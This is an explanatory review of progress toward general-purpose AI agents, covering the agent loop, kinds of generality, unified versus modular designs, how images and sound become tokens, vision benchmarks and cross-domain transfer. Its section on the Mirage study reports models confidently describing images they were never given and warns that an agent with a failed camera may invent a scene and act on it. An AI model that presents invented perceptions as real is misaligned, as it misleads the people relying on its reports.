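# Progress toward general-purpose AI agents that perceive, reason and act with people

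## What a general-purpose agent is and what is claimed for it

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its surroundings, choosing an action and seeing the result. A general-purpose agent (researchers also say "generalist") handles many kinds of task and setting without anyone rebuilding it for each. Current candidates include programs that operate ordinary software through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, robots that follow spoken or written instructions, and voice assistants that carry out requests in the middle of a conversation. Most are built on a large language model that engineers have extended to take in images or sound and to produce actions as well as words. Many researchers expect that combining perception and reasoning in this way will produce agents that work across many domains and interact naturally with people.

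Huang, Wake and colleagues (2024), in *Position Paper*, trace the ambition for a general-purpose agent back to the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where the field of AI began, and to the "Copy Demo" of 1970, in which a robot from Marvin Minsky's group at MIT looked at a structure of toy blocks and built a copy. The robot had separate modules for observing, planning and manipulating. Each of these problems proved so hard that research split into specialities, and much of the present enthusiasm comes from the belief that these can now be recombined.

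### The agent loop

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets out the usual formal description. Time runs in steps. At step t the agent receives an observation o_t, which may be a camera image, a screenshot or a stretch of sound. Its history h_t is everything it has observed and done so far: h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t). It also has a goal g. A policy, written π, gives every available action a probability in the light of the goal and the history, and the agent draws its next action from those probabilities:

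a_t ~ π(a | g, h_t)

The action changes the environment, a new observation o_{t+1} arrives, and the loop starts again. The agent usually sees only part of the true state of the world, s_t, so the policy needs the whole history and not just the latest image. For example, a cup that went behind a cupboard door three steps ago is still there, even though the latest image doesn't show it.

A person at the kitchen table tells a household robot, "Bring me the red cup." The robot's first observation contains the sound of the request and a picture of the room. Perceiving means identifying the words in the sound and the objects in the picture. If there are two reddish cups on the counter, one of them full of pens, reasoning means working out which one the person probably wants and whether to ask. Huang and colleagues count speech to people among an agent's actions, so the robot's first action may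 be a question, and the answer becomes part of its next observation. The robot then drives to the counter, reaches for the cup and closes its gripper. If the cup slips, the history now includes a failed grip, and the policy should choose a different action from the one that failed. Finally, the robot sets the cup down and checks with the person that it is the right one, because bringing the wrong cup is a failure even if the grip was perfect.

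In today's agents, π is a neural network, and training adjusts its internal numbers, the parameters θ. Such networks mostly work on tokens, the small units that a language model reads or writes, such as a piece of a word, an image patch, a slice of sound or a coded movement. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model typically learns to predict the next token in broad data. Fine-tuning trains that model further on data for a narrower purpose.

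There are two main ways to train for action. In imitation learning, the network learns to copy people's demonstrations of the task. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, adjusts θ to maximise the sum of log π_θ(a_t | g, h_t) over all the demonstrated steps, so that the network gives high probability to the demonstrators' actions. Zhu notes two weaknesses. First, the trained agent acts on histories shaped by its own mistakes, so a small error can lead it into situations that no demonstrator met, where it makes a larger one. Second, the formula does not reward it for doing better than the demonstrators.

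In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error instead of from demonstrations. It receives a reward r_g(s_t, a_t) that measures progress towards the goal, and training increases its expected total reward. The agent can surpass human examples this way, but it needs a great many attempts, which are slow on a robot and can break dishes. Developers therefore do much of the training in simulation, where the physics never quite matches that of a real kitchen.

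### Four kinds of generality

A generalist should maximise the average of that total reward over many environments and goals. This average depends on which environments and goals are included, and people use "general" to mean four different things without distinguishing them.

An agent that is general across tasks can fetch a cup, wash it and put it away. One that is general across settings can fetch the cup in a kitchen it has never seen. One that is general across embodiments can use the same model with different bodies, sensors and controls, such as two arms, one gripper on wheels or a mouse pointer. One that is general across people can serve whoever is asking, including someone with a strong accent or a child who calls the cup a "mug". Zhu gives tasks, environments and embodiments the symbols g, e and b, but has no symbol for the person, who is represented only through the wording of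 the goal and the sound in the observation.

Published tests seldom examine the same things. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 ways a robot's task can differ from its training, such as new lighting, a new arm or a reworded command. For 17 of these, it checks whether earlier work had tested them. Two well-known models it covers, π0 from the company Physical Intelligence and the open-source OpenVLA, are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are language models that take images as input and that developers have trained further to output robot movements. The tests of π0 included seven of the 17 and those of OpenVLA ten, with only five in common. None of the seven for π0 changed only the instruction.

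That omission matters, because a robot can cope with new surroundings and still depend on the exact words it hears. Physical Intelligence presented π0's successor, π0.5, as a model for "open-world generalization", meaning that it can work in places outside its training data. In the tests of *Colosseum V2* (2026), run mostly in simulation, paraphrasing the command cut the success rate of a two-armed π0.5 by 63.6% relative to its normal level, nearly as much as the 72.2% cut from giving it no command at all. An older imitation-learning model, ACT, barely changed under paraphrase, probably because it ignores language altogether. Residents would be adapting to the robot if they had to learn rules like those in *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026), in which researchers had a language model work out which phrasings suited a robot model best. One rule was to keep "coke" as "coke", never "cola" or "soda".

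A single overall robustness score is also not enough, because a model's rank can depend on what is changed in the test. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compared six robot models whose scores on a standard test were within 1.58 percentage points of each other. One of them, Cosmos Policy, ranked second when the testers disturbed the scene and fifth when they paraphrased the commands.

With speech, the gap in performance is between groups of people. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports an audit in which two commercial speech models answered 93.8% and 94.6% of spoken comprehension questions correctly for General American voices, but 88.1% and 89.8% for Mandarin-accented ones, so their error rates nearly doubled. Developers often do not check for this. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) found that only 12 of 61 evaluations in the technical reports of prominent speech-recognition models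 considered accent at all. *Voice Agents* (2026) points out that recognition quality determines whether a person can use a voice agent at all.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong form of the central claim is that the route to general agents is a single network that learns perception, reasoning and action together. The weak form is that combining them is useful but not sufficient. General agents may also need something else, such as far more experience of the physical world.

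In 2022, DeepMind's Gato used a single network to play games, generate text and control a robot arm. Two papers from early 2024, by overlapping teams at Microsoft, Stanford and UCLA, developed the idea into a research programme called "Agent AI". In one of them, Huang and colleagues make the case for the programme. They blame "over-reductionism" for blurring the goals of AI research, and hold that intelligence arises from the interplay of learning, memory, action, perception, planning and cognition, by which they mean whatever coordinates the others. For them, success would be a robot that comes out of its box, starts talking with a non-expert and quickly adapts to the chores of that home. They concede that most existing methods generalise poorly to unseen environments, and that developers have to prepare a large dataset for every new domain.

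The companion paper, *An Interactive Agent Foundation Model* (Durante, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024), describes an experiment with a small model of 277 million parameters, pretrained on 13.4 million video frames from simulated robots and two video games. Text, image patches and actions were all converted to tokens, and training penalised errors on all three at once. The team then fine-tuned the model separately for robotics, games and hospital care. On CALVIN, a test in which a simulated arm follows chains of five instructions, the pretrained model completed the first instruction in 64.8% of trials, against 20.6% for the same design without the joint pretraining. It completed all five in 1.9% of trials. The pretraining had contained no hospital data, but accuracy at rating intensive-care patients' agitation from video rose to 95.7%, against 92.6% for the best comparison model. So some skill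 carried over from robots and games, though the model became worse at producing text about the same hospital videos. Because each domain got its own fine-tuned version, the model is a shared starting point for several agents more than a single general one.

A recent and uncompromising statement of the strong form comes from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, whose *Pelican-Unify 1.0* (2026) calls for "unification rather than modular accumulation". The distinction is a technical one. In a modular system, engineers train the parts separately and pass the output of one to the next. In Pelican-Unify, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images or video) reads the scene, the instruction and the past actions, writes out its reasoning, and condenses the result into a list of numbers, z. From z a second network generates both a short video of what should happen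 next and the movements to bring it about. The quantity that training minimises is a weighted sum of the errors in all three outputs,

L = λ_text L_text + λ_video L_video + λ_action L_action,

and every term adjusts the shared parts. A badly predicted movement therefore changes how the model reads the scene.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, go further and predict that robotics will converge on the same single model that writes code, solves mathematics problems and operates computers. They built software that shows a physical scene on a screen, with buttons for moving about and selecting things, and gave it to an ordinary computer-use agent running on Google's Gemini Flash models. Changing only the software, they entered four research competitions in navigation and in picking out objects in 3D scans and video, and placed first, second, third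 and sixth. The result is striking for its generality across tasks, but it is weaker evidence for the strong form than it looks, because in the two object-selection contests the general model relied on separate specialist models in the software to draw the precise object outlines after it clicked. In addition, none of the four contests required a robot to touch anything.

A smaller experiment in the same paper bears more directly on the strong claim. Aggarwal and Welleck trained two models on the same 1,000 demonstrations of two tasks with a simulated pair of arms. One was π0.5, which has a dedicated component for producing movements, and the other was a plain vision-language model, which writes its movements as text. π0.5 succeeded in 59% of attempts and the plain model in 56%, so the dedicated component helped very little on these tasks. Aggarwal and Welleck accept that a humanoid, with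 many more motors, would need a more compact way of writing its actions.

Other researchers connect separate components rather than merge them. Google's SayCan (2022) used a language model to direct separately learned robot skills. *Towards General Embodied Intelligence* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model, a knowledge base, a reasoning mechanism and a body work together but remain distinct. It lists tying perception to action and learning continually after deployment among the unsolved problems.

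Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues against the whole approach in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. He argues that skill with symbols does not add up to physical competence, since a person can play a full game of Othello with pen and paper but cannot sweep a floor that way. He also objects that joined models keep a separate encoder and training objective for each kind of input, which leaves them without one coherent concept of, say, a cup. Yet he proposes a single perception system for text, images and video and a single action system for writing, handling objects and moving about, which takes unification further than most of its advocates do. Pelican-Unify, for example, starts from two networks that other teams had pretrained separately, one for vision and language and one for video. The main disagreement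 is over whether joint training at a late stage can repair a separation made at the beginning, and no experiment has yet settled it.

### What a breakthrough would have to mean

Most definitions of a breakthrough come from company heads, who speak of a "ChatGPT moment" for robots. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, has defined it in several ways. In August 2025, according to *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years* (Liu and Qiao, 2025), he described a humanoid in an unfamiliar place handing a bottle of water to one person in a large group, on its owner's instruction. By March 2026, his definition was a robot completing 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar scenarios, according to *China's Robotics Firms Race Toward Industry 'ChatGPT Moment'* (Ning, 2026). In August 2026, Wang said the moment was two to ten years away and that Unitree's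 robots still needed retraining for every new task, according to *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Two months later, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the forecast had shortened to one or two years, with a future general model as the possible cause, according to TechRadar's *Robots could get a 'ChatGPT moment'*.

Others use different milestones. Gao Yang, chief scientist of the Beijing company Spirit AI, expects that by mid-2027 a robot told to do something will take reasonable steps to "attempt the task". In the same interview (AsiaOne, *Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year*, 2026), Gao reports 90% success on simple tasks in structured living rooms and says entering homes is far harder. Abhinav Gupta, co-founder of the American company Skild AI, which has hundreds of robots in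 factories, thinks the "GPT moment" for robots has already come (Tutova, *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here*, 2026). Gao and Gupta are describing different events, so their claims conflict less than they seem to.

Wang's 80/80 rule is the most useful of them because a robot can fail it. But it is lenient. A robot that succeeded at 80% of tasks in four out of five homes and none in the fifth would pass with an overall success rate of 64%. The rule also doesn't account for who gives the instructions or test whether the same model could control a different body. A fair test of generality would fix the tasks and homes in advance, forbid retraining between them, count only completed tasks, and let many people make requests in their own words.

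Even a robot that passed would not prove the strong claim, because a well-built modular system might pass too. Deciding between the two forms of the claim requires comparing a jointly trained system with a modular one that gets the same data and computing power. *Pelican-Unify 1.0* reports better results than its strongest modular rival on a real robot arm, including on zero-shot tasks, for which the model had no training examples. However, the tasks involved operating industrial control panels, which is very different from working in an unfamiliar kitchen.

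## How images, sound and text enter one model

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and a photograph must be converted to the same form before the model can use it. The usual conversion has four steps. Suppose the photograph is the household robot's view of the kitchen counter, 448 by 448 pixels.

### From pixels to tokens

The software first cuts the 448 × 448 pixel picture into square patches, 14 pixels on a side. This gives a grid of 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. Each patch consists of 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, which give the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel.

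The patches then go through a vision encoder, a neural network that replaces the raw colours of each patch with a list of numbers describing what the patch probably shows. A plain red patch could belong to a cup or a curtain, and the encoder uses the surrounding patches to work out which. It also takes in each patch's position in the grid, because the colours alone don't show where the patch belongs in the picture.

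In the third step, the software joins each two-by-two block of neighbouring patches, which leaves 256 tokens, each covering 28 × 28 pixels. A projection then converts each block into a list of the same length as the language model's word tokens. In its simplest form this is

x = W [u₁; u₂; u₃; u₄] + b,

where u₁ to u₄ are the encoder's lists for the four patches, placed end to end, and training sets the values of W and b. In Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, x is 5,120 numbers long, according to Qwen, the company's model team.

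Finally, the 256 image tokens join the words of the request in one sequence, and the language model relates them through attention. For each token i, the network computes a query q_i, and for each token j that i can draw on, a key k_j and a value v_j. Token i then receives a weighted average of the values, with weights

w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d),

where d is the length of the queries and keys. If the picture comes first and the request is "Bring me the red cup", the word "red" can put most of its weight on the tokens that cover red things. However, nothing in the formula forces any weight onto the image.

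### What detail and time cost

At one frame a second and 256 tokens per frame, ten minutes of video is 600 frames, or 153,600 tokens. Qwen3.8-27B accepts 262,144 tokens without special settings, so the clip would take up more than half of its capacity. One frame a second is still too slow for much of what happens in a kitchen. A cup that falls from a counter 90 centimetres high reaches the floor in about 0.43 seconds, so the whole fall can happen between two frames. At thirty frames a second, the same ten minutes would need 4.6 million tokens.

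Giving a model more frames from a video can improve its score. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the frame limit across 234 video tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a test of everyday visual judgement. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 17.9 percentage points higher with a limit of 500 frames than with a limit of 10.

More frames usually mean less detail in each. Qwen samples two frames a second by default, and its recommended budget for videos about an hour long is 224k tokens. An hour at that rate is 7,200 frames, which leaves about 32 tokens for each, an eighth of the number in the kitchen example. That may be enough to show that somebody took a cup, but not which cup.

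Single images lose detail too, mostly when software shrinks them to fit the model's input. If a photograph 4,032 pixels wide is reduced to 448, letters 18 pixels high on a label shrink to 2 pixels, too small to read. Doubling the width and height of the input preserves more detail but quadruples the number of tokens. Because attention compares tokens in pairs, the number of comparisons grows about sixteenfold. Qwen3.8-27B avoids some of this computation by using full attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. The other 48 use a less computationally demanding kind that keeps a running summary of fixed size, which cannot hold every detail of a long video.

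The number of tokens that video uses limits how much of its history an agent can keep. Eight hours of video at one frame a second would be 7.4 million tokens, so a working robot has to discard or summarise most of its day. It may discard something it needs later, such as the moment when a cup went behind a cupboard door.

Sound enters the model in a similar way. Software typically turns a recording into a chart of how loud each pitch is over time, cuts the chart into slices, and passes them through an audio encoder and a projection. The resulting tokens can carry tone of voice, which a written transcript leaves out, but they can also be expensive. *Alibaba expands Qwen3 family with 1 trillion parameter Max* lists Qwen3-Omni, which accepts speech, images and text, at $4.57 per million tokens of audio input, compared with $0.94 for images and video and $0.52 for text.

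### Attaching an encoder or training on everything from the start

Most vision-language models use "late fusion", in which engineers connect a pretrained language model to a pretrained vision encoder with a projection, then continue training on images paired with text. This saves a lot of computing because both parts are already trained. The encoder is often CLIP or a relative of it, which learned to match pictures with their captions. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) argues that late fusion limits how deeply the two parts can combine, because they learned from different data with different objectives. Matching a picture to a caption such as "cups on a kitchen counter" does little to train an encoder to preserve the direction a cup's handle points, which a robot needs to grasp it.

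In "early fusion", developers train a model on images and text together from the beginning. The model in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* has no vision encoder. A single projection layer passes image patches directly to the language model, which must learn to interpret images while it learns language. The developers lose the advantage of starting with a vision encoder and a language model that are already trained.

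The evidence has shifted towards early fusion, though two studies disagree about small models. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models and found no inherent advantage in a separate encoder. Early fusion did better at small sizes and was more efficient to train. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) finds that, at any given size, early fusion better preserves skill with text while late fusion gives better vision. The advantage in vision shrinks as models grow, so early fusion becomes preferable at large scale. The studies may disagree about small models because Shukor and colleagues compared designs in models trained from scratch, while the later work varied the point in training at which images are introduced.

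Those are two separate choices, and the word "native" doesn't distinguish between them. Qwen calls Qwen3.8-27B a "native vision-language model", although it contains a vision encoder. Benjamin Spiegel's complaint about separate encoders therefore applies to some models that their makers call native. The scaling results give some support to the strong claim for joint training, but they cover only images and text, so they don't show that the same holds for movement.

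### Reasoning over words and going back to the picture

Once the picture is in the sequence, the simplest way to reason about it is to describe it in words and work from the description. This is often adequate for questions like "which cup is red?" but much worse for shapes that are hard to put into words. In one puzzle from *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), three winding lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to coloured bins. Google's Gemini 3 Pro described each line's route ("curves down", "goes up to green"), but it switched lines at a crossing and swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core. Chen and colleagues attribute the error to compressing continuous shapes into language. The image tokens remain in the sequence while the model writes, so it can attend to them again, but it cannot recover detail that they never held.

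Alternatively, a model can edit the image while reasoning. *Thyme* (2025) describes one that can write short Python programs to crop, rotate or resize an image or adjust its contrast. A separate program runs the code and returns the result as a new image. In the kitchen example, a label that fills 112 × 112 pixels of the input gets only 16 tokens, but it gets 256 if it is cropped and enlarged to 448 × 448. The extra tokens provide more detail only if the crop comes from the original photograph, since enlarging the shrunken copy adds no information.

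*Self-Evolving Code-with-Image Reasoning* (2026) separates this kind of inspection from a more radical method. With fixed tools such as crop and zoom, the model looks at what comes back and composes the answer itself. In the other method, the model writes a program p_k at each step, and the environment E runs it on the image I together with the saved state s_{k−1} from earlier steps:

(s_k, o_k) = E(p_k; s_{k−1}, I)

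The output of the last program, o_K, is the answer. This suits questions that even a detailed description of the picture can't answer, such as what share of it is a certain shade of red, to three decimal places.

Looking at an image again can help a model correct its mistakes. Guo and colleagues compared models answering in one pass with the same models inside harnesses, the software that supplies a model with tools and observations. The score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rose from 30.8% to 51.3% on 388 tasks, using a median of 72 steps. Across four such pairings, failures fell from 944 to 759, mainly because the models caught cues they had missed or corrected objects they had misidentified. Errors about depth barely changed, from 102 to 101, since zooming into a flat image doesn't reveal how far away things are. A robot can move its camera to judge depth, which these models could not do.

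Inspecting an image more does not always make a model more accurate. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models 161 tasks on scientific images, along with tools for running code and inspecting the images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, though Claude used the tools 3.6 times as often. Guo and colleagues also saw agents reason their way from a correct first reading to a wrong one.

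### Tests of basic seeing

*BabyVision* tests skills that people acquire before or alongside language. Its 388 questions ask a model to follow a line through a tangle, find the odd one out among similar shapes, count stacked blocks or continue a visual pattern. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. When the test appeared in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led the models with 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. Counting blocks was especially hard for the models. The best was right 20.5% of the time, while the adults made no mistakes. Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to groups of 20 children. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, three-year-olds averaged about 40% and six-year-olds about 65%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored about 45%.

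Scores on *BabyVision* then rose quickly. Qwen reports 65.7% for Qwen3.8-27B, and 85.6% when it can run code. The previous model of the same size, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 28.9% without code. Gains on other visual tests were much smaller, so the *BabyVision* scores alone are a poor measure of how much the model's vision improved overall. Its score rose only from 84.1% to 85.9% on RealWorldQA, which asks about ordinary scenes, and from 62.5% to 65.5% on ERQA, a test of reasoning for robots. This pattern would fit training on puzzles like those in *BabyVision*, for which Chen and colleagues had collected 1,400 practice examples.

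The gain from code fits the view that language is the bottleneck, but a test of image generators suggests it isn't the only one. Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of the questions so that the generators could answer by drawing on the picture, for example by tracing a path through a maze. The best generator got 18.3% right and solved none of the mazes. If the only problem were putting shapes into words, drawing should have helped more, though these scores are not directly comparable with the written ones.

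*Humanity's Sixth Sense*, from October 2026, goes beyond recognition to test inferences a person would make at a glance, such as whether a vehicle fits between two parked cars or why someone has stopped running after a bus. Its 522 tasks use 288 images and 234 silent video clips. Answers are free-form and must satisfy every point on the marking list. Twenty people scored 93.1%, while GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6%. Scale Labs has since listed Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4%, but its lead over GPT-6 Astra is well within the margin of error.

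The human figure is high partly by design, because Guo and colleagues admitted a task only if three reviewers in turn approved its answer, and 85% of the proposed tasks failed. But the gap of nearly 40 points is too large for this screening alone to explain. Although they excluded tasks that needed only sharp eyesight, they traced 53% of the models' failures to misjudging things visible in the picture, such as an object's size or the way it was facing, and only 5% to faulty logic. The models averaged 24.4% on questions about people's intentions and roles and 34.1% on the rest, which is a poor sign for agents meant to work with people.

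### Whether models look at the image at all

High scores on visual tests don't prove that a model used the images. For example, a model can often correctly answer "is there a cup?" about a photo of a kitchen counter without using the photo, because most kitchen counters have a cup on them. The strongest evidence for this concern comes from *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), which tested leading models on questions about images without giving them the images. On 200 questions in 20 subject areas, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. On six widely used benchmarks, four models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy without the images. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed, and it outscored both the leading models and radiologists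 on the held-out test.

Standard training permits this, as *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) shows with a short argument. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The value of the image is the uncertainty about the answer that it removes once the question is known:

β = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H measures uncertainty. If β is small, a model that ignores the image has almost the lowest possible training error, and more data of the same kind will not correct it. The size of β depends heavily on the subject. Across ten domains, seeing the image raised accuracy by anything from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points. At least one of five commercial models could answer 46.1% of the questions blind.

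Changing the questions gives similar results. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) keeps 540 images fixed and varies how the questions are written. All eleven models did worse on questions derived from the image alone, whose wording offers few clues to the answer. On these questions, open models scored 10–16% and proprietary models 27–38%. These questions may also be harder, so the drop doesn't measure guessing alone.

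Some of the most dramatic numbers in *Mirage* also overstate the problem. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, on which random guessing would score about 50%. Asadi and colleagues also "cleaned" three benchmarks by deleting every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test with five options per question, this removed 77% of the questions, and GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on the rest. But if three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of five-option questions, so the filter would delete about half of even a test that was impossible to answer without the images. The remaining questions are also the ones whose wording leads models to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images.

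Tests that are harder to answer by guessing give better evidence that models use images. When Guo and colleagues removed the pictures and videos from *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%, and to 2.4% on the questions with still images. Current models can therefore get a lot of information from an image when the question requires it. The objection that models guess without using the images does discredit many older benchmark scores, especially in medicine.

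It also exposes a practical danger for agents, whose cameras and screenshots sometimes fail. A model that can't see a counter may describe a plausible one and reach for the cup, instead of reporting the problem as a person would. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the surrounding software compare the model's answers with and without the image. If they don't differ, the model probably didn't use the image. In a companion study of heart-scan models, checks of this kind cut the rate of invented images to zero without reducing diagnostic accuracy.

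## Whether one shared model learns more than separate ones

Training on images and text together from the start seems to help large models, but many agents also have to move. If one shared model does learn more than separate ones, a robot that learns from photo captions, video games and phone screens as well as its own demonstrations should fetch cups better than one that learns from demonstrations alone. Researchers call this improvement "transfer". When the other material makes the robot perform worse, they call it "interference" or "negative transfer".

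### How to measure transfer

Let A be the task of fetching cups, D_A the demonstrations of it, and D_B the data from everything else. Transfer to A is the score on A after joint training minus the score after training on A alone:

T_A = S_A(D_A + D_B; N, C) − S_A(D_A; N, C)

Here N is the number of model parameters and C is the amount of computing used to train the model. D_A, N and C must be the same on both sides, because more demonstrations, a bigger network or longer training can each raise the score even without D_B. Transfer can also differ by direction, so captions might help a robot fetch cups while the cup demonstrations make it worse at writing captions.

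A shared model can outperform a separate one because it is larger or trained for longer, rather than because it learned from other tasks. In a hypothetical example, a model with 2 billion parameters is trained on 1,000 cup demonstrations for 10,000 steps and succeeds in 50% of attempts. A model with 8 billion parameters is trained for 40,000 steps on the same demonstrations plus 9,000 from other tasks, and succeeds in 64%. The 14-point gain seems to be transfer from the other tasks. But when the larger model is trained on the cup demonstrations alone, it reaches 59% after 10,000 steps and 64% after 40,000. Size therefore accounts for 9 points and longer training for the other 5, so there is no gain from transfer.

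Comparing models trained with equal computing is a hard test for the joint model, because much of its training goes to other tasks. With 100 attempts per model and success rates near 60%, the difference between two models' success rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a 5-point lead may be due to chance.

### The first generalists

DeepMind's Gato is a single model for games, text and a robot arm. In *A Generalist Agent* (2022), Reed, Żołna and colleagues converted data from 604 tasks into flat sequences of tokens and trained one set of weights on all of them. This showed that one network can hold many skills, which does not mean that the skills improved one another. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) judged that Gato did not fully benefit from its shared framework.

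*PaLM-E* (2023) reports a more direct test. Google's PaLM-E model takes in camera images and writes a plan in words, which separate low-level skills then carry out. In one experiment, it planned how a simulated robot should grasp and stack objects, with only 320 training examples for each of two planning tasks. Trained on that robot's data alone, it succeeded in 30.6% and 32.9% of cases. When the researchers added data from other robots and a large collection of images and text, the same design reached 74.1% and 74.6%. All the robot data together made up only 8.9% of the training mixture.

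The joint model gained more than 40 points on both tasks, though it probably also had more training in total. Another version of PaLM-E, whose encoder divided the scene into separate three-dimensional objects, did at least as well without the large mixture, scoring 82.5% and 76.2%. The broad data may therefore have compensated for an input format that suited the tasks badly.

*Open X-Embodiment* (2023) tested whether data from some kinds of robot can help a model control others. A collaboration of 21 institutions pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot, and the experiments used data from nine of those kinds. In 3,600 trials on six robots, the researchers compared models trained on one robot's data with models trained on the pool. One model was RT-1, a small network with 35 million parameters. For robots with little data of their own, the pooled version of RT-1 had an average success rate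 50% higher than the version trained on that robot's data alone. For robots with plenty of data, pooling lowered RT-1's success rate from 40% to 27% in tests at Stanford, from 30% to 27% at Berkeley and from 92% to 73% on Google's own robot.

RT-2-X, a far larger model trained on the pool, scored 50%, 30% and 91% in the same three tests. The researchers concluded that the small network lacked the capacity to absorb so much varied data. That is plausible, but RT-2-X has 55 billion parameters, more than 1,500 times as many as RT-1, and had also learned from images and text on the web. Its scores therefore don't show how much the other robots' data contributed.

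The same work has a cleaner comparison between two models of 55 billion parameters. RT-2 learned robot actions only from Google's robot, while RT-2-X learned them from the pool. The researchers tested both on Google's robot, using skills that appeared only in recordings of a different arm, the WidowX. RT-2 succeeded in 27.3% of attempts and RT-2-X in 75.8%. Without the main WidowX dataset in the pool, RT-2-X succeeded in 42.8%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from that dataset. Pooling did not help with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, where RT-2 scored 62% and RT-2-X 61%.

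Gains have stayed uneven in newer robot models. In *StarVLA* (2026), a single model trained on several benchmarks scored 57.3% on a set of 24 tasks, compared with 48.8% for the best specialist, but it was only competitive on most of the other benchmarks. *StarVLA-α* (2026) tested how model size affects this kind of joint training. A model with 4 billion parameters did much better than one with 2 billion on one of the tests, but going up to 8 billion added less than a point.

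### Robots, games and screens in one model

Apple's Generalist Embodied Agent (GEA) covers a much wider range of domains, including robot arms, household navigation, video games, planning and phone screens. In *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*, Szot, Mazoure and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an open vision-language model on 2.2 million recordings of successful behaviour. The recordings had no common format for actions, since a tap on a phone is easy to put into words and the motion of an arm is not. The team therefore kept taps and game moves as text and trained an encoder to turn every continuous movement into two new tokens, each from a list of 512. One token approximates the movement, and the other corrects the error in that approximation.

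To measure transfer, Szot and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter version on six domains together, and separate copies on one domain each. Every model received the same number of training updates. The table gives success rates, except for Procgen, a set of 16 video games, where it gives the percentage of an expert's score. In Habitat Pick, a simulated robot picks up a named object in an unfamiliar house. AndroidControl tests single steps on a phone, and BabyAI tests navigation in a grid world.

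| Test | One domain | All domains | All domains, average of three other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat Pick | 54.5 | 57.0 | 49.5 |
| CALVIN | 35.5 | 48.0 | 43.8 |
| Procgen | 23.7 | 24.5 | 27.2 |
| AndroidControl | 48.9 | 50.5 | 49.2 |
| BabyAI | 82.1 | 84.7 | 81.7 |

Szot and colleagues conclude from the first two columns that training on all the data helps on every test. The averages in the last column, which come from their check on random variation, weaken that conclusion. They put the joint model 5 points below the specialist on Habitat Pick and about level with it on AndroidControl and BabyAI. Only the gains on CALVIN and Procgen remain. The specialists' scores are uncertain too, because each comes from a single run. But the results were similar when the team trained the model on pairs of domains: adding a second domain greatly improved scores on CALVIN and Procgen but often lowered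 them on Habitat Pick and BabyAI.

Online reinforcement learning, in which the agent practises in a simulator during training, had larger effects, but with little sign of transfer beyond the three domains in which the agent practised. In the full model, with 7 billion parameters, it raised success on Habitat Pick from 60.5% to 82.5%, success on a test of planning household chores from 15.5% to 50.0%, and the Procgen score from 36.1% to 44.0%. The average on the other domains rose only from 69.5% to 70.5%, and the score on Atari games fell from 40.3% to 32.7%, even though they resemble the Procgen games.

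Reinforcement learning also depended on earlier imitation. When Szot and colleagues applied it directly to the original vision-language model, the model never matched the Habitat Pick performance of the version that had first learned from demonstrations. Reinforcement learning probably added so much after imitation because successful demonstrations rarely show how to recover from a mistake.

### One generalist against the best specialists

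NVIDIA's Vesta (2026) is an 8-billion-parameter model that locates objects, navigates, answers questions about scenes and plans a robot's next subtask. A separate model produces the movements. NVIDIA compared Vesta with individual rivals and with a hypothetical ensemble of the best rival in each category.

| Category | Vesta | Best rival in that category |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding scenes | 68.7 | 64.8 |
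| Locating objects | 69.9 | 69.4 |
| Planning actions | 75.4 | 38.5 |
| Navigation | 55.5 | 55.4 |

On average, Vesta scores more than 20 points higher than the strongest single rival and more than 10 points higher than the ensemble. But about nine-tenths of the lead over the ensemble comes from planning, and their scores are close in the other three categories. Slightly more than half of the lead over the strongest single rival comes from navigation, where the other general models scored zero.

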